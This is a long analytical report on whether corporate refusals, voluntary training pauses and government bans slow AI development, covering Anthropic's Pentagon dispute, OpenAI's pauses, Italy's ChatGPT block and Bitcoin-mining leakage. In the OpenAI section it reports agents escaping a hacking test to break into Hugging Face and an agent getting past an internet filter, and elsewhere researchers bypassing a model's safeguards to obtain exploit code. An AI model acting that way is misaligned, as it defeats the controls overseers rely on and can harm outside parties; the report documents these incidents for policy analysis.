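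Google removed its pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. On 1 May 2026, agreements by Google and seven other firms to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use" became public (DefenseScoop, 2026). Google's refusal may have delayed the Maven programme by some months while new contractors took over, but there is little sign of a longer delay.

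### Police and facial recognition

In June 2020, during nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three large companies set limits on facial recognition within four days. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred the police for one year from using the face-matching part of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. Microsoft said it did not sell facial recognition software to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed its use.

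These limits have lasted better than Google's. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021 and has not announced an end to it. Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for, and in 2024 Microsoft also barred American police departments from using the OpenAI models on its cloud for facial recognition. However, IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics platform that was to include face matching for law enforcement, and in January 2024 the US Justice Department's inventory of AI systems listed an FBI project using Amazon's Rekognition.

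American police forces could keep using facial recognition because most had bought it from companies other than those that withdrew. NEC and Idemia were established suppliers. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet, claimed more than 600 law-enforcement customers at the start of 2020 and about 3,100 two years later. The companies that withdrew had little police business to lose, which probably explains why their limits survived and why those limits had so little effect.

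### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic had much more at stake. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Defence and intelligence agencies already relied on Claude, the company's family of models, for work such as intelligence analysis. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic held out for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the contract language it had received made "virtually no progress" on either, and on 26 February Amodei announced that he could not in good conscience agree.

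In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label it normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government could then forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products, so the company stood to lose other customers as well as the Pentagon.

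The May agreements came only nine weeks after Amodei's statement, and ChatGPT and other systems were to replace Claude on the classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* concluded that any company setting limits on military use would lose its place to one that set none. That may overstate what the new suppliers conceded. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in the contracts. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether any supplier has agreed to the two uses that Anthropic refused.

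Anthropic challenged both designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case extends to "any person". The Washington judges therefore did not need to find hostile intent. They also attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no link to Anthropic's public advocacy.

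The surviving designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). If the ruling stands, the next refusal will be riskier; National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military says it needs.

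The refusal has held for nine months. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, a figure that no court has assessed, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes. The company still raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. The refusal did not immediately end military use of Claude. *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post relaying CNBC, says that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 20 November that it was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to do, which does not rule out other work.

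As attempts to stop a use of AI, these refusals mostly failed through leakage, and faster than models of a race between developers would predict. Rival suppliers already sold something close enough, so the delay was roughly the time needed to sign a new contract. But people who refuse often have a smaller aim, which may be to avoid taking part or to have the question argued in public. Anthropic's dispute put the limits on military AI before two courts, which would not have happened if the company had signed.

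### A promise to pause, and how it changed

Anthropic had also promised to stop building models in certain circumstances. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the harm they could do. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and with no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would delay their release and, where necessary, pause the training of stronger ones. The promise applied whatever rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

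In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered further tests. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. Amodei called the delay "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

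Anthropic was already softening parts of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training a level 3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025, it had set general thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed tests, as Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

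Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the third version, the company no longer commits to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the company published in June, gave its reasoning, which was that a pause by one company mainly changes who leads. Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, calls this offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one of the rivals would always decline.

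The new rule reduces the delay less than it seems to, because a company that stays stopped after losing its lead adds little further delay. But Anthropic can easily escape the rule because it estimates its own lead.

### Longer delays, weaker promises

Anthropic's delays grew longer after it weakened the promise. It held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic delayed only the release, and an unauthorised group gained access to the model the same day Anthropic announced it in April.

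It is hard to tell how voluntary such delays are. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that several of the company's choices were costly but thinks that other legitimate considerations sometimes forced it to act as it did. The government had also suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks that summer, as Fortune reported.

On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

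Amodei published the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

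Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. But the delay sets the frontier back by six weeks only if Anthropic leads by at least that much.

### Fourteen days or ninety

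The essay's other measure targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Companies already use AI to write code and filter training data. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for models to build their own successors, one after another, without human involvement or understanding. He wrote that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

He proposes a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. He wants a law that initially requires all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen the period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it would keep the cycle of models helping to build better models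 from getting out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps with the next.

The older models keep working during the wait, so the rule costs less than 14 days of progress. If research runs r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/r) days

of research at the new speed. Suppose the new model makes research 10% faster. A 14-day wait then costs about 1.3 days, and a 90-day wait about 8. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the costs rise to 7 days and 45. The brake is weak while AI gives modest help and becomes stronger as each model speeds up the work more, which is at least the right way round for a rule meant to prevent a runaway.

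In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) arrives at a larger figure but still finds it hopeless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days. By the formula above, the delay would be 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research and fewer than 8 days if each raised it by 10%.

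Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step and an experiment, and says it may get longer. But he is asking Congress to make everyone wait at least four times as long as he will on his own. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to release models and keep pace with rivals. If that is right, the difference is unusually direct evidence for his claim that competition limits what one company will do.

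The experiment could also make the world less safe. In Gan's simulations, a similar rule that applied only to the leader had that effect. Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Gan tested, so the effect should be smaller.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began to release Astra six days after lifting that hold.

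A longer pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI ended that run and announced that it would pause the rest of the training and testing of its most capable models, along with work in which those models used tools. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

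These pauses count against the view that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI paused twice in two months, even with rivals close behind, and the second pause covered more than one product. But a pause after an accident can end once the company is satisfied that it has fixed the problem, while a pause meant to delay dangerous AI in general has no natural end and harms the company more the longer it lasts. OpenAI has since cited the competitive harm from the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

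### Did the frontier slow down?

Rivals kept releasing models during the slowdown. Google brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. The count of four comes from Freedom Bunker, a blog scornful of the slowdown, so it warrants some caution. Anthropic also kept releasing models while calling for restraint. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. The delayed training run was for a later product, so models already on the way still came out.

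No index yet shows progress at the frontier slowing. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 a year Epoch measured from September 2024 onwards. On another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the top score from 53 to 58 during September alone.

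Those figures can't settle the question, because they come from before Anthropic's training delay and from the start of OpenAI's long pause. Later figures may not settle it either. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, and the time between record-setting models can easily vary by more than six weeks for ordinary reasons. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so if Anthropic's next model is late and a rival's sets the record in the meantime, the index will keep rising.

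Anthropic's development was speeding up before the delay. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. METR thinks around 80% of the acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the earlier pace, a company that paused for six weeks could then do twelve weeks' worth of work in the next six, which would put it back on its old schedule.

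### Does good practice spread?

Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread to its competitors rather than only handing them the lead, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and when recruits turn down other employers, he asks them to say which of Anthropic's practices decided the matter. Once a few have done so, he writes in the November essay, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can exert the same kind of pressure.

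There is some evidence that when one company adopts safety commitments, others follow. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading companies issued their own versions. But companies can also weaken their commitments in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy of February 2026, the company's willingness to stop also depends on its rivals.

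The embedded evaluators are a better test, since Anthropic made a definite promise that others could copy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged within days to match it, and the White House accord later that month endorsed outside audits across the industry. The promise spread faster than almost any safety law could have, but the companies have not fully delivered on it. In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that they are doing good things by letting evaluators in but are not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR published its findings on Anthropic, but according to Tech Trenches, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

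Having an evaluator present also doesn't delay a release, so other companies can copy the practice, and job applicants can see whether they have. Delaying a training run is costly and almost invisible to applicants, so the mechanism Amodei describes should work much less well for delays.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic has to be at or near the front to have the most influence on other companies' safety standards, and being there pushes it to build more powerful AI sooner. Amodei concedes the tension, but he also says that a company can still raise others' standards to some extent without being in the lead. That makes it harder to justify staying at the front for the sake of safety.

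Competition is only part of Amodei's case for carrying on. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes Anthropic can build it safely. He says the company would stop if it no longer believed this. An agreement that included every rival would address only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that everyone joined. If he wouldn't, then the race is not why Anthropic continues, and the company would still oppose a treaty that ended it.

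### What outsiders can check

Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). If a leading company gave up its business over the danger, the public and governments might take it more seriously, a benefit left out of calculations based only on the lag between companies. No company has tried this. Every pause so far has been short enough for the company to stay in the race, so these pauses provide little evidence of what a full stop would do.

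Short pauses are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, provides a partial check. It disclosed that the company had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. But the prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, and five weeks later Amodei's essay presented it as an example of responsible conduct.

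The 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside. Anthropic's rule forbids capabilities research but allows safety research, and the same experiment can often serve both. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of the work its new models do in their first two weeks. Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

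Anthropic's share price doesn't clearly show what the six-week delay cost. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which gives little sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. But a major share index added the company that same day, and funds that track the index had to buy its shares, so the essay's effect can't be isolated.

Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI raised the same problem on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They argued that a laboratory that slows down alone can't know whether the others are slowing too. They proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and use perplexity to help show when a model reaches one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.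 Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar a la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its own figures with internal code that its rivals cannot inspect.

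## What happens when one government bans AI products or data centres at home?

Unlike a company's voluntary pause, a government's ban is compulsory, and the government can demand proof that companies are obeying it. But its orders normally apply only on its own territory or to firms within its legal reach. Because a chatbot runs on distant computers, users can get round a block just by hiding where they are. If a government bans the computers themselves, their owners may ship them abroad.

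### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. The authority had no general power over AI, so it relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets national authorities limit a company's use of personal data, and DataGuidance's *Italy* lists five articles that the authority believed OpenAI had broken. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data in bulk to train its models. A later decision that recounts the case, Garante Privacy (2024), also mentions false information about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check, although the service was meant for users over 13.

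The order temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body of the Council of Europe. In *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, Garante Privacy promised to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI did enough to satisfy the regulator, and Italians regained access on 28 April, four weeks after losing it.

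The block led OpenAI to name "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, let users keep their conversations out of training data, and give people a way to object to the use of their data (Chiara, 2025). It did not obviously slow AI development, and the authority had not set out to do that. OpenAI's models already existed, and the company could keep working on new ones in California.

### What Italian programmers did

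Two economists at Monash University in Australia used the sudden block to study how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They took their data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action. The economists compared the change in Italy after the block with the change over the same days in countries without a block, a method called difference-in-differences.

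The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), compared about 1,800 Italian users with 6,400 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's block, then recovered. But releases are rare, with about 2.4% of these users publishing one on an average day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

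*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced it a year later with a larger study and reached a different conclusion. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and covered the four working days before Easter and the same four days a week earlier. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their suggested edits. Experienced programmers did slightly less of the more routine work of closing reported problems.

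The economists think ChatGPT's code in early 2023 often contained mistakes that beginners could not spot, though they accept that the chatbot may simply have distracted people. The study also does not show how programmers manage without any AI, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that Italians were getting round the block. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52.2 points higher on the first working day, and 20.6 points higher on average over the week, than they estimated it would have been without the block, using the other EU countries as a comparison. They also checked Tor, a network that hides a user's location by relaying traffic through several computers. Use of its unlisted entry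 points, which websites find harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed.

People who wanted to evade the block could do so quickly and easily, but it is unknown how many did. Searches for VPNs show interest in evading it, but the economists had no daily figures on how many Italians then used one. Many employers also forbid VPNs on work computers.

### The American order against Fable 5

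On 12 June 2026 the United States imposed a different kind of ban. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two versions of Anthropic's newest model, which the company had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

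Americans lost access too. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. A company that runs a model on computers it controls can withdraw it worldwide in hours. The order cut off access much more effectively than the Italian block did, because a VPN can't reach a service that the company has turned off everywhere.

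The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the test, older and weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. This is one side of a dispute, and Anthropic wanted the suspension lifted. But if Anthropic is right, the suspension removed very little danger while those other models stayed available.

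Officials relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June they let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. A Commerce Department spokesman described the two weeks of talks as a way to keep America's lead in AI while protecting its security (Fortune, 2026). Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers could use it the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

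Eighteen days was too short for many customers to move to a rival, but some had begun to consider it. Fortune (2026) reported that Japan had suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. The same article described DeepSeek's V4, a Chinese open model, as roughly level with American models released in February and March. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so no government can switch it off for everyone as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Under a longer ban, foreign users could have switched to a model only a few months behind.

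### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Both orders restricted finished products. To stop AI development, a government would have to restrict the computing that produces it. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the best-measured case of a country expelling a large computing industry.

Bitcoin mining adds transactions to the currency's public ledger. Specialised computers called rigs make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the owner of the first rig to guess correctly receives new coins. The rigs' combined guessing speed, called the hashrate, is measured in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second, or EH/s. Because rigs everywhere do the same work, researchers can add up the hashrate in each country before and after a ban.

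China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was falling before the government banned mining in June 2021. It dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. In May it was 44%, or 70.9 EH/s, and in July the reported figure for China was zero. *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), on DSHR's Blog, relays these monthly figures from Cambridge University and calls the crackdown "dramatically effective".

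The ban reduced the world's total Bitcoin hashrate only briefly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December the total had reached 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

Miners packed rigs into shipping containers and sent them mainly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada. The American hashrate grew from 42.7 EH/s in August to 71.0 in January. Kazakhstan's peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October. Repeated power cuts and a week without internet followed, the government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners, and by January the country's hashrate had fallen to 24.8 EH/s.

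Many miners also stayed in China. In September 2021 the country's reported hashrate jumped from zero to 30.5 EH/s, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have rebuilt an industry of that size in a month, and the Cambridge researchers think it more likely that miners had continued in secret. They had probably used VPNs to appear to be abroad in July and August, then grown confident enough to stop. By January China's hashrate was about 56% of its level before the ban.

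### How much of the mining leaked?

Cambridge's country shares and totals allow an estimate of leakage.

| Hashrate in EH/s | China | Rest of the world | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 70.9 | 90.2 | 161.1 |
| August 2021 | 0 (reported) | 120.7 | 120.7 |
| January 2022 | 39.6 | 148.0 | 187.6 |

The simplest way to estimate leakage is to divide the growth in mining abroad by the fall in China. By August the rest of the world had gained 30.5 EH/s and China had lost 70.9, so leakage was 43%. By January the rest of the world had gained 57.8 and China's loss had shrunk to 31.3, which gives 185%. Relocation can't explain a figure above 100%. Mining was expanding anyway, and this method counts all of that expansion as leakage.

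A better estimate compares each figure with what it would have been without the ban. Let g be the factor by which mining would have grown everywhere. Then

leakage = (actual rest of world − g × 90.2) / (g × 70.9 − actual China).

The world total grew by 8% in the four months before the ban, from about 149 EH/s in January 2021 to 161 in May. If it had grown at that pace for another eight months, g would be 1.166 by January 2022. The rest of the world would then have reached 105.2 EH/s without the ban and China 82.7, so

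leakage = (148.0 − 105.2) / (82.7 − 39.6) = 42.8 / 43.1 = 99%.

By the same method, 33% of the lost mining had reappeared abroad by August, three months after May, and nearly all of it had reappeared within eight months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If mining would have grown by 30% over the eight months without the ban, leakage was 58%, and the ban reduced the world total. If it would have grown by 10%, leakage was 127%, which would mean that the ban somehow increased mining. If China's share had kept falling at its earlier pace, the ban would have displaced about 20 EH/s instead of 43, but almost all of it would still have reappeared elsewhere. The locations are uncertain because Cambridge gets them from a few mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards, and VPNs can disguise where miners are. Cambridge listed Germany with 3% of world mining,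 though the researchers knew of no significant mining there.

Bitcoin's design also pushes leakage towards 100%. The system issues new coins at about the same rate however many rigs are running. When Chinese rigs shut down, the owners of the remaining rigs earned more coins for the same work, which gave people abroad a reason to buy more rigs. Some of the growth abroad therefore came from new rigs, and the Chinese rigs they replaced may never have left the country.

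Covert Bitcoin mining has survived China's ban. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* ranks China third in the world. The article's US figures imply a world total of about 1,030 EH/s, so China's 14% would be roughly 144 EH/s, twice what it had before the ban. Newer rigs make more guesses with the same electricity, so power use has not necessarily doubled. Canaan, which makes rigs, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022, which suggests that the mining is real. Traders told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that many rigs were going to Xinjiang, but the newsletter could not confirm it.

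### Why AI data centres are harder to move

AI computing should move less easily than cryptocurrency mining. A good mining rig in 2021 cost several thousand dollars, weighed about as much as a small suitcase and used about 3 kilowatts of power. It needed a fan and a modest internet connection. Each rig worked independently, so an owner could spread hundreds of them over sheds and small power stations, and a power cut lost the owner only the coins the rigs would have won in that time.

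Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips connected by very fast links. A server with eight good AI chips from 2023 uses about 10 kilowatts and costs around $300,000, and the newest designs need liquid cooling. A large site may use hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and the building, substation and power lines can take years to complete. An owner could ship the servers abroad but would have to leave the rest behind. A site that large is also hard to hide, which makes a covert industry of the kind seen in China much less likely.

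The price of the equipment affects what its owners look for in a new site. A mining rig cost about $2,000 per kilowatt of power it used, while an AI server costs about $30,000 per kilowatt. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for one kilowatt costs about $525. That was a quarter of the price of a rig, so miners chose sites with cheap power, but it is less than 2% of the price of an AI server. If the server loses its value evenly over five years, each month it sits unused wastes $500 per kilowatt, nearly as much as a year's electricity. AI companies will therefore pay a lot for a site that is ready soon, and the delay caused by a ban can hurt them even if they eventually build elsewhere.

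A data centre that is already running is harder to move than one that is only planned, because a company that hasn't built yet can have its chips delivered to another country. A ban on new construction should therefore push a larger share of the affected activity abroad than an order to close existing sites. AI also has no fixed worldwide reward like Bitcoin's, so if one country stopped building, others would not automatically build the same amount in its place.

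### Singapore and Johor

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres. Existing ones were using about 7% of the country's electricity and taking up scarce land. It ended the halt in 2022 but kept tight limits, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four bidders. Across a narrow strait, the Malaysian state of Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 megawatts, counting sites that were planned or under construction.

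Singapore's halt on new data centres probably caused part of the growth in Johor. Johor is close enough to serve customers in Singapore with almost no delay, so it was an obvious alternative for companies that could not build in Singapore. But Johor also had cheap land and power, and Malaysia courted the industry. Much of the boom came in 2023 and 2024, after Singapore had lifted the halt, when demand for AI was rising worldwide and Chinese companies wanted computing capacity outside China.

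The leakage rate is unknown because nobody knows how much Singapore would have built without the halt. If it would have added 150 megawatts a year, the total over three years would have been 450 megawatts, less than half of Johor's total in 2024. Even if all of that had moved to Johor, most of Johor's growth would have had other causes. Singapore's limits after 2022 may have displaced some more capacity. Singapore did save electricity and land, as it intended, but for a government trying to limit the amount of AI computing in the world, Johor's growth would have been a serious failure.

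### American towns vote on data centres

In the United States, the strongest resistance to data centres has been local. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 45 local measures in the elections of 3 November 2026, of which 33 had passed by the next morning. Later counts are more lopsided. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists 41 measures in 10 states and reports that voters chose new limits in 40 of them. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a tally by the election website Ballotpedia of at least 50 measures on ballots during 2026, with 46 of the 47 decided so far going against the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects.

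Most people voted because of concerns about power bills, water, noise and land, and few of the measures were complete bans. In Ohio, Granville, Hubbard and Urbana each voted by more than three to one to ban all new data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported that a measure in Kansas put a ten-year ban on any centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it. Voters elsewhere approved 180-day pauses or limits on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts.

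A limit of 25 megawatts still allows serious AI work. If a good chip from 2023 uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, such a site could run about 16,700 of them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would pass 10^25 operations, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's threshold for an advanced system, in 17 days. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same site nearly five years, so the limit does block the largest runs locally, unless a company links several sites.

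Local opposition has stopped some projects. Smartland Energy withdrew its zoning request for a $900 million data centre in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, after residents filled public meetings and challenged the approval process, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. More than three quarters of voters then approved a 25-megawatt limit. In Sunbury, also in Ohio, 78% voted for the same limit, which the article says blocks a $2 billion centre that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028. It is unclear whether Amazon or Smartland will build the same capacity elsewhere. If they do, the votes will only have moved the computing.

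There are reasons to expect much of the blocked construction to move elsewhere. The United States has nearly 39,000 county, town and city governments, and a developer needs only one that is willing and has enough power. State law often protects projects that already have their permits. According to National Law Review, finished and fully approved sites are also becoming more valuable, because the new limits make competing sites harder to build. Higher rents benefit companies that already have capacity and make it more profitable to build in places without limits. Something similar happened to Bitcoin miners outside China, though sites with enough spare power for a data centre are much scarcer than sites for a mining rig.

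### Texas and the national bill

A state can close off far more sites than a town can, and Texas matters more than most states. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, reports that Texas has over 400 data centres and passed Virginia in data-centre growth in August. The governor, Greg Abbott, had encouraged the industry to come, but in 2026 he paused all new data-centre connections to the grid during an energy audit. This is narrower than a ban on construction, because developers can continue with other work while they wait, and some may be able to generate their own power.

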